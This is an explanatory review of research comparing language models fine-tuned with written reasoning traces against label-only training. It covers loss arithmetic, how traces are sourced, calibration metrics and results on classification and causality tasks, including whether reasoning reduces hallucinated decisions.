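# Training language models to reason before deciding, and whether it reduces hallucinated decisions

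## What it means to train a model to reason and then decide

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In many of its uses, the text ends in a decision, such as a label on a message, a refusal, a call to a software tool, or a short answer. Developers adapt a general model to such a job by supervised fine-tuning, which means training it further on example inputs paired with the outputs they want. Each output can contain only the decision, or written reasoning followed by the decision. Including the reasoning has become common practice because developers expect a model that writes out its reasons to make better decisions and fewer baseless ones. Experiments support this expectation on some tasks and contradict it on others.

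Suppose a bank wants to sort customer messages into "fraud", "dispute" and "other", and one message reads, "The hotel charged my card twice for the same night." A label-only example pairs this message with the label "dispute". A trace example adds a reasoning trace before the label: "The customer recognises the hotel and mentions no lost card or unknown purchase. One stay appears twice on the account. That is a billing dispute." Many papers call this trace a rationale or a chain of thought. Label-only fine-tuning trains a model on messages paired with bare labels, and trace fine-tuning trains it on the same messages with traces before the labels. A model that answered "fraud" to this message, as though the customer had reported a theft, would have made a hallucinated decision.

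### The two losses

Both kinds of training minimise a cross-entropy loss. For each token of the example output, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token: 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.7 for one half, about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the decision and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities of a model with parameters $\theta$. If the decision is a single token, label-only fine-tuning has a single term, and Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, write it this way:

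$$L_{\text{label}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

For trace fine-tuning, let the trace consist of the tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, train one copy of a model to produce the trace and the label joined together, and a second copy, with the same settings, to produce the label alone. Averaged over tokens, as is standard, the loss for the longer output is

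$$L_{\text{trace}} = -\frac{1}{n+1}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) + \log p_\theta(y \mid x, r)\right]$$

With a 300-token trace and a one-token decision, the loss is an average over 301 tokens, and the decision is one of them, or 0.33 per cent. If the trace tokens have an average loss of 0.5, the overall loss is 0.498 when the model gives the right label a probability of 0.99, and 0.514 when it gives that label 0.01. Switching from a nearly certain right decision to a nearly certain wrong one therefore raises the loss by about 3 per cent.

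Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) object to the standard loss for this reason in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. They train guardrails, models that screen prompts for harmful requests. For these models, a wrong label matters far more than a clumsy sentence in the trace. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) makes the same objection to the loss for models that reason over images.

Counting terms is only a rough guide to influence, though. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows mathematically that the push training gives to a correct token's score is proportional to one minus the probability the token already has. Three hundred tokens of stock phrasing at 0.99 each add up to a push of 3, while a decision at 0.01 contributes 0.99, about a quarter of the total. The decision can also contribute very little. Once the trace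 reads "That is a billing dispute", the model can nearly copy the label, so anything it learned about telling disputes from fraud came from training on the trace tokens. Human explanations often give away the label too. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected explanations of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and a network that saw only the explanation recovered the label in 96.83 per cent of test cases.

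One way to correct the imbalance is to average the loss within each part of the output and then add the averages. With two parts of equal weight, the decision in the bank example would supply half the loss instead of 1/301 of it. Islam and colleagues use this method for the reasoning, the label, the explanation and the formatting, and report that the exact weights matter little.

Masking goes further and takes the trace out of the loss altogether. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the general form, in which every output token $z_i$ has a weight $w_i$ of 0 or 1:

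$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i \log p_\theta(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})$$

A mask of all ones gives the ordinary trace loss. Setting the mask to zero on the trace leaves only $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r)$. Unlike in label-only training, the model still reads the trace before it predicts the label. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this property to train a model on its own mistakes. It masks a wrong first answer so that the model isn't trained to produce it, but keeps the answer in view while the model learns to criticise and revise it. Masking the whole trace gives the model no direct practice in writing traces, so the method suits a model that can already reason. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) applied it to such a model, which continued to reason but decided no better than before.

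### Where the traces come from

Few datasets include reasoning, so a person or a model has to write it. Usually a stronger model, called the teacher, writes the reasoning, and a smaller student model is trained on it, a process called distillation. A model can also write reasoning for its own later training. In both cases, the developer has to choose whether to show the correct label to the model writing the reasoning.

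A teacher model can read the message, reason, and commit to a label, after which the developer discards traces that end in the wrong label. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write traces this way, with up to ten attempts per question, until they had 20,000 training examples for each dataset. The filter checks only the label, so a teacher that picks between two labels at random has a $1 - 0.5^{10}$, or 99.9 per cent, chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. With five options, the chance is still 89 per cent. Real teachers do better than chance and their attempts are not independent, but this calculation shows why a right label is weak evidence of sound reasoning when there are few options. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) warn of this for binary decisions and call filtering out bad reasoning in such cases an open problem. When they drew more varied samples to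 get more passing traces, the models trained on those traces performed worse, because more of the right answers rested on wrong reasoning.

Not everyone filters out incorrect reasoning traces. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 long traces, only 53.6 per cent of which their grader judged correct. They deliberately kept the incorrect ones because they wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning. That may be reasonable for competition mathematics, but it is riskier for a classifier, where the last token is the output that matters.

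Filtering also removes the hard cases. If the teacher never reaches the right label for a case, no trace survives, and the student trains only on cases that were already easy. Zelikman and colleagues ran into this problem when training a model on its own traces. The model stopped improving once it solved no new problems. They therefore put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint, asked for a trace again, and deleted the hint before training. They aptly called this "rationalization".

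When a teacher is given the label before it writes a trace, the trace can be a justification after the fact. A teacher told that the hotel message is a dispute will pick out what favours "dispute", but if told that the message is fraud, it may well produce an equally fluent paragraph about an unauthorised second charge. The trace then doesn't show whether the facts lead to the label. The student has to write the same kind of trace without a label, so it may learn to settle on an answer early and argue for it. Islam and colleagues make a related complaint, that teachers shown the correct label support "a predetermined decision". Their own traces come from a model that sees only the prompt and writes the best case for "safe", the best case for "unsafe", and a comparison of the two. They still use the label during training, in an extra loss term that pulls the comparison towards the correct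 side.

Human writers face the same difficulty. The annotators for *e-SNLI* could see the label, but Camburu and colleagues still estimated an error rate of 9.62 per cent in the finished explanations.

Label-first traces can still be useful. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, Zelikman and colleagues measured 60.0 per cent accuracy after label-only fine-tuning, 68.8 per cent with filtered traces, and 72.5 per cent when they added label-first traces. On grade-school mathematics, adding label-first traces raised accuracy only from 10.1 to 10.7 per cent. Accuracy is also distinct from faithfulness, which is whether a trace reflects what actually produced the decision. A teacher that never saw the label can still choose an answer first and then write a justification for it, and a student trained on after-the-fact justifications might still use the text it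 writes to reach its decision.

### A short history

*e-SNLI* is an early example of training a model to reason and then decide, with mixed results. A recurrent network that explained before labelling reached about 81.6 per cent accuracy, against 83.96 per cent for one that labelled first, although its explanations were more often correct. *STaR* applied the idea to a pretrained model of 6 billion parameters and needed only a handful of human explanations as examples. A year later Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, trained small models on a teacher's labels and rationales as two separate tasks, with a loss of the form $L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{rationale}}$. Their 770-million-parameter student beat a prompted model of 540 billion parameters on one benchmark, using 80 per cent of the training data. The student does not need to write a rationale before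 it answers, so its gain shows that rationales can be useful training material, but not whether reasoning before each decision helps.

The long traces of recent years come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model samples its own outputs, with no example traces to imitate. An automatic check gives each output a reward, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded outputs more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek applied this method to a large base model. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, while the traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. DeepSeek then fine-tuned student models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek found that these outperformed small models it had trained directly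 with reinforcement learning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys the replications that followed, mostly on mathematics and code. Most controlled comparisons of training with and without traces use open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to the strongest models.

### What counts as a hallucinated decision

There is no agreed measure of hallucinated decisions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and separate those that contradict the prompt (intrinsic) from those that contradict the training data or the outside world (extrinsic). This works for statements, but a decision such as "block this card" is not true or false in the same way.

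In their survey *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (2024, published in ACM Computing Surveys in 2025), Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell found existing definitions of hallucination "extremely disparate" and proposed one meant to cover decisions. They define a hallucination as an output that could pass as plausible but violates hard constraints, departs from the behaviour wanted in deployment (a softer constraint), or is irrelevant to the task. Developers choose their own metrics for each of the four criteria, which the survey calls compliance, desirability, relevancy and plausibility. Examples include robots that try to handle objects that do not exist and programs that call functions on invalid locations.

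This definition of hallucination is flexible, but it is too broad for the present question. A robot's plan with two unnecessary steps departs from desired behaviour and looks plausible, but it contains nothing made up. From here on, a hallucinated decision means one that a model makes as if its input or knowledge supported it, when neither does. Such a decision can still be correct if the model guesses luckily, and a careful, well-supported decision can be wrong if it relies on a misleading message.

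Support is hard to observe directly, so experimenters use proxies. Some measure how far a model over-predicts one label, such as "yes, this caused that", but a model that guesses evenly would show no such excess. Some count wrong facts in short answers, which does not separate invention from ordinary mix-ups. Others ask unanswerable questions and count the replies, but a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score unless the test also includes answerable questions. Calls to nonexistent tools are easy to detect automatically but cover only a small part of the problem. Acting without needed information, such as closing an account when the customer has not named one, comes closest to the narrow sense, but someone must decide beforehand what information is needed.

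Several of these measures depend on abstention, which means declining to answer or act without sufficient grounds. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading discourages it. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, a guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3, while abstaining scores 0. A 1-or-0 reward in RLVR creates the same incentive to guess, unless the training set contains cases where abstaining is the correct answer.

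### Consistency, confidence and calibration

Consistency can mean that a model makes the same decision when it answers the same message several times or in several wordings. It can mean that the decision matches the trace, which it doesn't if the model reasons its way to "billing dispute" and then outputs "fraud". Or it can mean that the decision matches a belief the model has stated, which it doesn't if the model puts the chance of fraud at 5 per cent and then blocks the card anyway. None of the three guarantees a right decision, and a model can make the same mistake every time. Inconsistency can, however, reveal a guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked one model for a person's birthday, to be given only if known, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

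Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Researchers in this literature measure confidence in three ways. Yaldiz and colleagues use the probability of the decision token. Zhu and colleagues sample ten traces with their answers and use the share that gave the most common answer. Others ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

The readings can disagree on a single message. Let the model write ten traces, seven ending in "dispute" and three in "fraud", with each label receiving a probability of 0.99 once its trace is complete. Token probability gives 0.99 and the vote share gives 0.7, and if asked, the model might write "90 per cent". The gap has a simple source. The probability of a decision given the message alone is an average over all the traces the model might have written:

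$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

Voting estimates the left-hand side, while the token probability after one trace is only the last factor on the right. A label-only model has no trace, so its token probability is the left-hand side itself. The token probabilities of the two kinds of model are therefore different quantities.

The usual score for calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

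$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $N$ is the number of predictions overall. Take ten predictions that fall into three bins:

| Predictions | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.125 |
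| 2 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.21, or 21 points on the percentage scale that some papers use. Lower is better, but a model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is useless for deciding which cases to hand to a person. If it reported 0.6 for all ten predictions and got six right, its ECE would be zero. So Yaldiz and colleagues look at ECE together with the spread of confidence values. They also put equal numbers of predictions in each bin, while Zhu and colleagues use bins of equal width, so figures from the two papers are not exactly comparable.

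### Why reasoning could help, and why it could harm

A trace lets the model break one hard prediction into several easier ones. In the addition experiments by Zelikman and colleagues, a model that wrote out the sum digit by digit reached 89.5 per cent accuracy, against 76.3 per cent for one trained without the working. A trace can also help with recall, because once the model writes down a relevant rule, that rule becomes part of the text on which the decision depends. The model can also use the trace to check its work. Muennighoff and colleagues show their model counting two r's in "raspberry". When they append the word "Wait" to keep it from stopping there, it recounts and finds three.

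Reasoning can also harm the decision by the same route. If the trace for the hotel message contains the invented sentence "the customer says the card is missing", the label "fraud" follows sensibly from it. Chakraborty and colleagues link such errors to a mismatch between training and use. In training, the model predicts each token after correct text, but in use it predicts each token after its own text, mistakes included, so an early hallucination makes later ones more likely. Even without stating anything false, the model can lean towards one label early in the trace and then add support for it, which one might call self-persuasion.

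The evidence is divided on how often each of these happens. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, collect studies in which reasoning techniques reduced hallucination and others in which reasoning models hallucinated more than ordinary models. They add that a false conclusion is harder to spot when it follows an orderly argument than when it is stated alone.

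## Eighteen tasks trained with and without written reasoning

Measuring how often reasoning helps and how often it harms requires more than one task. Zhu and colleagues ran the same comparison on 18 datasets, using LLaMA-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The datasets cover seven categories: arithmetic word problems, common-sense questions, sentiment and topic labels, paraphrase detection, inference between sentences, word senses, and working out whom a sentence refers to. For each dataset, they compared a copy of the model trained on filtered GPT-3.5 reasoning traces with one trained on labels alone. They took a model's most common answer in ten attempts as its decision, and the share of attempts that gave that answer as its confidence.

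This design doesn't measure hallucinated decisions directly. Accuracy counts all wrong decisions, including ordinary mistakes. ECE is a slightly closer measure because it reflects overconfidence, such as when a model gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten.

Trace fine-tuning lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks. It raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four arithmetic datasets, including 50.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. It also raised accuracy on both sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. The losses were smaller and varied in size. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points on QQP, where the model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. It fell by 0.2 points on the sentiment dataset CR, so at least one of the 11 losses is too small to matter.

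The direction of these effects was robust. Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on six datasets with Qwen-7B, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and LLaMA-2-13B, and then with traces from two stronger teachers, LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini. Traces harmed some tasks every time. Prompts written by two other people gave the same pattern of gains and losses, as did training on mixtures of datasets. A search over learning rates and training lengths did not change which tasks gained and which lost, but it cut the loss on QQP from 9.2 to 4.7 points, so about half of that loss came from the training settings.

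### Calibration and the fitted line

Trace fine-tuning gave a lower ECE than label-only fine-tuning on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks where it helped most, the four arithmetic sets and ARC-Challenge, average ECE was 0.059 with traces and 0.506 without. Most of that gap arose because label-only training made calibration worse. Before any fine-tuning, the same model averaged 0.122 on these tasks when it answered directly.

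Repetition may explain part of the damage. Zhu and colleagues went through each dataset repeatedly until they had enough traces, and GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems. If the label-only set kept the repeats, the model trained on it saw identical question–answer pairs many times, while the model trained on traces saw a new one each time. *Answer-Conditioned Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Few-Shot Industrial Vision with Small VLMs* (2026) tests similar repetition on small image datasets. Showing each labelled image four times drove the training loss almost to zero, a sign of memorisation, while training on varied traces for the same number of steps did not. The traces gave higher accuracy on three of the four tasks.

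Across the 18 tasks, the change in calibration closely follows the change in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.97. Write $\Delta\text{Acc}$ for the accuracy gain from traces and $\Delta\text{ECE}$ for the fall in ECE, so that positive values of both are improvements. The fitted line is

$$\Delta\text{ECE} = 0.7479\,\Delta\text{Acc} + 0.0456$$

The right-hand side is positive when $\Delta\text{Acc} > -0.0456/0.7479 = -0.061$, so on this line traces improve calibration unless they lower accuracy by more than about 6 points.

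That threshold is rough. For CR, the line predicts a 4.4-point drop in ECE, but the actual drop was 0.3 points. With the tuned settings, accuracy on QQP fell by 4.7 points, which is within the threshold, but ECE still got slightly worse. The slope and intercept also differ between models. When Zhu and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 with and without reasoning, but did not train it, their fitted line put the threshold at 7.4 points.

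Part of the correlation is arithmetic, so the line alone doesn't show that reasoning makes a model both more accurate and more aware of its own limits. Suppose a model votes unanimously on every question. Its confidence is always 1, so all its predictions land in the top bin and its ECE is $1 - \text{Acc}$, its error rate. Comparing two such models gives $\Delta\text{ECE} = \Delta\text{Acc}$ exactly, so the correlation is perfect but is not evidence of self-knowledge.

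Real votes are not always unanimous, but a weaker assumption leads to nearly the same place. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. For two such models,

$$\Delta\text{ECE} = \Delta\text{Acc} - \Delta\text{Conf}$$

where $\Delta\text{Conf}$ is the change in average confidence. Unless confidence moves a great deal, the two improvements have to rise and fall together. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by 50.9 points and ECE fell by 54.4, so the extra right answers could account for almost all of the better calibration.

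The intercept suggests that at equal accuracy the trace-trained model would have an ECE 4.6 points lower, but the line's error on CR is nearly as large. The tuned runs give better evidence that calibration does not depend on accuracy alone. On GSM8K, tuning left the accuracy gain at 50.9 points but shrank the ECE improvement from 54.4 to 39.4 points. The calibration advantage of traces thus depends heavily on how the developer trains the two models.

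### Does task difficulty explain the gains?

Zhu and colleagues attribute both effects to task difficulty, arguing that traces help on hard tasks and distract on easy ones. They correlated the accuracy gain with three measures of difficulty. The correlation was 0.93 for accuracy after label-only training (lower means harder), 0.71 for the length of the traces that untrained LLaMA-2 wrote, and 0.001 for the length of GPT-3.5's traces. The last result is awkward because GPT-3.5's trace length is the measure they had checked against an established difficulty score. They suspect that GPT-3.5 had trained on similar problems, which would distort its trace lengths.

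The paper also offers a formula for predicting the gain from label-only accuracy, but prints it with the wrong sign. As printed, $\Delta\text{Acc} = 0.8031\,\text{Acc}_{\text{label}} + 0.6730$, a model that was already 90 per cent accurate would gain 140 points. The matching plot has a reversed accuracy axis and shows larger gains where label-only accuracy is lower, so the slope must be negative:

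$$\Delta\text{Acc} = 0.6730 - 0.8031\,\text{Acc}_{\text{label}}$$

With this correction, traces help when label-only accuracy is below about 84 per cent. Here too, some of the correlation is built in, because label-only accuracy is on both sides of the equation. Adding it to each side gives

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{trace}} = 0.6730 + 0.1969\,\text{Acc}_{\text{label}}$$

As label-only accuracy rises from 20 to 90 per cent, predicted accuracy with traces rises only from 71 to 85 per cent. The trace-trained models did moderately well on nearly every task, while the label-only models ranged from poor to excellent. This fits the difficulty account, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that arithmetic needs intermediate steps and most of the other tasks don't.

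Newer results support the simpler account. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.4 per cent on GSM8K after training on questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55 per cent after training on traces from three commercial models. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, it scored 11.3 per cent without traces and 12 to 16 per cent with them. Evidently, a task can be too hard for a small student model to gain much from traces.

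Traces may not help when a task is difficult in another way. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen1.5 models on Chinese language tasks. Their 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 57.8 per cent on the linguistics tasks with label-only training. The corrected formula predicts that traces would raise this score by 21 points, but they lowered it by 12. Different models and a different language could easily change the size of the effect, but the formula also gets its direction wrong.

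### Why reasoning hurts easy tasks

Zhu and colleagues collected 100 test cases that the label-only model got right and the trace-trained model got wrong. In 57 of them the trace was illogical, in 18 it was sensible but missed the point, and in 23 it only restated the question. In the other two, the trace supported one answer but the model gave another. The decisions were therefore almost always consistent with the reasoning, but the reasoning was flawed. The sample excludes cases that only the trace-trained model got right, so it shows the kinds of error but not how common they are.

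In one of the 100 cases, the model had to sort the question "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?" by topic. In its trace, the model noted that the question was about a position and concluded "entity", but the dataset's label is "human being". Someone who knew only the label names might well choose "entity" too, since the right answer depends on a convention among the annotators.

Such conventions are common. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the predictors in 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option without training on the task. Jev scored below the original method on 34 of 46 test sets, and Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of these shortfalls mainly to conventions not stated in the label names. Jev wasn't trained on traces, so this doesn't test their effect. It does suggest that label-only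 training may be good at absorbing unwritten rules, which a teacher can't explain in a trace unless it has learned them.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether including any trace at all lowers accuracy. On three tasks where traces had lowered accuracy, they replaced each trace with meaningless placeholder tokens, matching the average trace length for that task. Accuracy returned to the label-only level. They conclude that the content of the traces caused the drop, not the format or the extra computation.

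This doesn't rule out the possibility that learning to write real traces crowds out learning the label, as the arithmetic of the trace loss suggests it could. The placeholders always came in the same order, so the model could soon predict them almost perfectly, after which they would have little effect on training. Real traces never become that predictable, so they could keep affecting training.

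Shi and colleagues tested this possibility more directly by training models on labels and traces as separate outputs for the same input, varying only how they combined the losses. When they averaged the loss over all tokens together, which lets long traces dominate, the 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 70.5 per cent accuracy when answering directly. When they averaged the label and trace losses separately before adding them, it reached 77.0 per cent, compared with 73.4 per cent for label-only training. Long traces can therefore crowd out the labels, but developers can fix this by averaging the two losses separately.

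Even with the fix, the same model's accuracy dropped from 77.0 to 65.5 per cent when it wrote a trace before deciding. Annotators examined 400 such failures in the 7-billion-parameter version and found mostly misreadings of the text and few errors of logic. Shi and colleagues explain that many of these tasks depend on one key phrase, but a model writing a trace tends to work through the whole passage, and each extra sentence is another chance to misread.

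### Later comparisons

The main experiment by Shi and colleagues is the closest replication. It compared training on traces with training on labels alone across five types of task, with three runs of each. Training on traces lowered average accuracy at every model size reported, by 12 points in the smallest model and 4 in the largest. Unlike GPT-3.5 in the earlier study, their teacher model saw the correct label before writing each trace.

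Size matters even more in a study by Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*. A single large teacher answered the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, and Qwen2.5 students trained on one set of answers or the other. On general multiple-choice questions, reasoning hurt the smallest student and helped the larger ones:

| Parameters | Shi and colleagues: label only | With traces | Boizard and colleagues: ordinary answers | With traces |
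|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 73.4 | 61.3 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 3 billion | – | – | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7 billion | 88.5 | 80.0 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14 billion | – | – | 82.3 | 90.4 |
| 32 billion | 91.4 | 87.0 | – | – |

The two halves of the table measure different things. The teacher's ordinary answers often include a sentence or two of explanation rather than just a label. Boizard and colleagues also trained on general instructions, not on the tasks they tested, so neither kind of student had much chance to learn a dataset's conventions. That may be why traces look better in their study. Training with traces also took more compute. On these questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained without traces matched a 3-billion-parameter student trained with them, while using a fifth of the training compute.

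Larger models do not always benefit from written reasoning. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) compares models that score how relevant a passage is to a search query. Reasoning consistently made them less accurate, especially the larger ones, because it pushed them towards a plain yes or no and they missed partial relevance. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) reports a similar result. Label-only training reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.332, against 0.284 and 0.291 for training on two styles of reasoning trace. In one dementia case, the model that wrote traces gave too little weight to several modest risk factors that mattered together. Both tasks depend on adding up weak evidence, which may be hard to do in a short written argument.

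In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), where models judge how persuasive an image is, fine-tuning on reasoning traces gave the best accuracy on three of four models and came close on the fourth. Asking the label-only models to reason before answering lowered their accuracy by 5.5 to 9.4 points, so a developer who wants a model to give written reasons when it decides has reason to train for them. Reasoning may help more on subjective judgements in general. *TextReasoningBench* (2026), which tests prompting without training, also finds larger benefits on subjective tasks and no consistent benefit across text classification as a whole.

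The evidence on calibration is less settled. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), prompting vision-language models to reason improved the ECE of vote shares in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, but mostly worsened the ECE of token probabilities. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for vote shares in base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text. These models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but lost this calibration when they reasoned first. The researchers argue that a model can match its confidence to its accuracy only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer, which it often can't do when the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't done yet.

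The choice of baseline may explain much of this disagreement. Zhu and colleagues compared traces with label-only fine-tuning, which had already ruined the model's calibration on arithmetic. In the untrained LLaMA-2-7B, reasoning lowered ECE on three of the five tasks and raised it on the other two.

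## Judging whether one event caused another

In some tasks, one kind of mistake is plainly a hallucinated decision, and its rate is more informative than accuracy alone. In event causality identification, a model reads a text with two marked events and decides whether one caused the other. If the model answers "causal" when the text gives no sign of a causal link, its decision has no support. In one news sentence, a lawyer argued that his client should stay at a clinic until a judge approves her placement. The annotators say that "argued" did not cause "approves", since the judge has not approved anything yet. Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, restated the sentence, wrote that this "implies that there is a causal relationship", and answered yes.

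*Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (Zhao and Yan, 2026) shows that small models often judge unrelated events to be causally linked, and that fine-tuning on reasoning traces can reduce this error. On EventStoryLine, a collection of annotated news stories, the model without this fine-tuning answered "causal" for 94.7 per cent of the causal pairs and 88.8 per cent of the non-causal ones. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) suggests that models learn this bias from ordinary writing, because writers mark causes with words such as "therefore" but rarely mention that two events are unrelated. The paper adds that the causes of the error still need proper study.

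### The causal hallucination rate

Zhao and Yan measure the bias with a causal hallucination rate (CHR), the accuracy on causal pairs minus the accuracy on non-causal pairs:

$$\text{CHR} = \text{Acc}_{\text{causal}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{non-causal}}$$

A positive rate means that the model leans towards "causal", and a negative rate means that it leans the other way. They also report mean accuracy (mAcc), the average of the same two accuracies. Together the two figures give back the accuracy on each class:

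$$\text{Acc}_{\text{causal}} = \text{mAcc} + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{CHR}, \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{non-causal}} = \text{mAcc} - \tfrac{1}{2}\text{CHR}$$

Despite its name, the rate does not count hallucinations. Suppose a test has equal numbers of causal and non-causal pairs, and the model always answers one or the other. It answers "causal" for all the causal pairs it gets right and all the non-causal pairs it gets wrong, so the share of "causal" answers is

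$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{Acc}_{\text{causal}} + (1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{non-causal}})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{CHR})$$

The rate therefore depends only on how often the model answers "causal", not on whether it does so for the right pairs. Flipping a coin would give a rate near zero. A model that never produced a readable answer would too, because both its accuracies would be zero. MuTQA, a published prompting method, lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's rate to 46.0, but mean accuracy was 28.8 per cent, far below what guessing would achieve. A lower rate is an improvement only if mean accuracy also rises.

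### How the traces are made

Existing datasets for this task contain only yes-or-no labels, so Zhao and Yan had to generate reasoning traces. A large reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, writes two demonstrations, one for a causal pair and one for a non-causal pair. Llama-3.1-8B uses both as examples to write a trace and a decision for each training pair. Zhao and Yan discard every trace that ends in the wrong decision. The student model then rewrites the remaining traces in its own words, with the original as a reference. If a rewritten trace ends in the wrong decision, they use the original instead.

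The last step is a check that rewriting has not raised the traces' perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For a trace of $n$ tokens, it is the exponential of the average loss:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure about each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. A trace with low perplexity under the student model resembles what the student might have written itself.

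Keeping only the examples with right answers shifts the training mix towards causal pairs. The teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, also leans towards "causal". Without the demonstrations, it gets about 89 per cent of causal pairs right but only 29 per cent of non-causal pairs. The sizes of the training and test sets imply that about 84 per cent of the causal pairs passed the filter, against 43 per cent of the non-causal ones. Passing is weak evidence of good reasoning on a causal pair, and stronger evidence on a non-causal one, because the teacher labels most pairs "causal". The filter also gives the student information from the labels, which may be how it reached a higher mean accuracy (66.0 per cent) than its teacher (59.0 per cent).

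### What training changed

Zhao and Yan divided the 20 news topics in EventStoryLine into five groups and tested on each group after training on the others. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the last two columns below follow from the reported rate and mean accuracy:

| Method | CHR | Mean accuracy | Causal pairs right | Non-causal pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 83.5 | 53.0 | 94.7 | 11.2 |
| Prompt to reason first | 69.8 | 51.5 | 86.4 | 16.6 |
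| Prompt with the two demonstrations | 69.6 | 55.3 | 90.1 | 20.5 |
| Label-only fine-tuning | 66.7 | 56.7 | 90.1 | 23.4 |
| Traces without rewriting | 23.4 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.8 |
| Full pipeline | 6.3 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 62.9 |

Prompting barely helped. Dr.ECI, which splits the question into smaller ones across several model calls, made the results worse, and the model answered "causal" every time.

The model fine-tuned only on labels still called most non-causal pairs causal, which is strange because most of its training pairs were non-causal. A model that had learned only the mix of labels would have answered "non-causal" every time, so this result suggests that the label-only model had learned very little. The training settings may explain this. Each run made one pass over the data and packed short examples together into longer sequences, so the number of updates depended on the total amount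 of text. Bare labels add almost no text, so the label-only model probably had several times fewer updates than the models trained on traces, which makes it a weak baseline.

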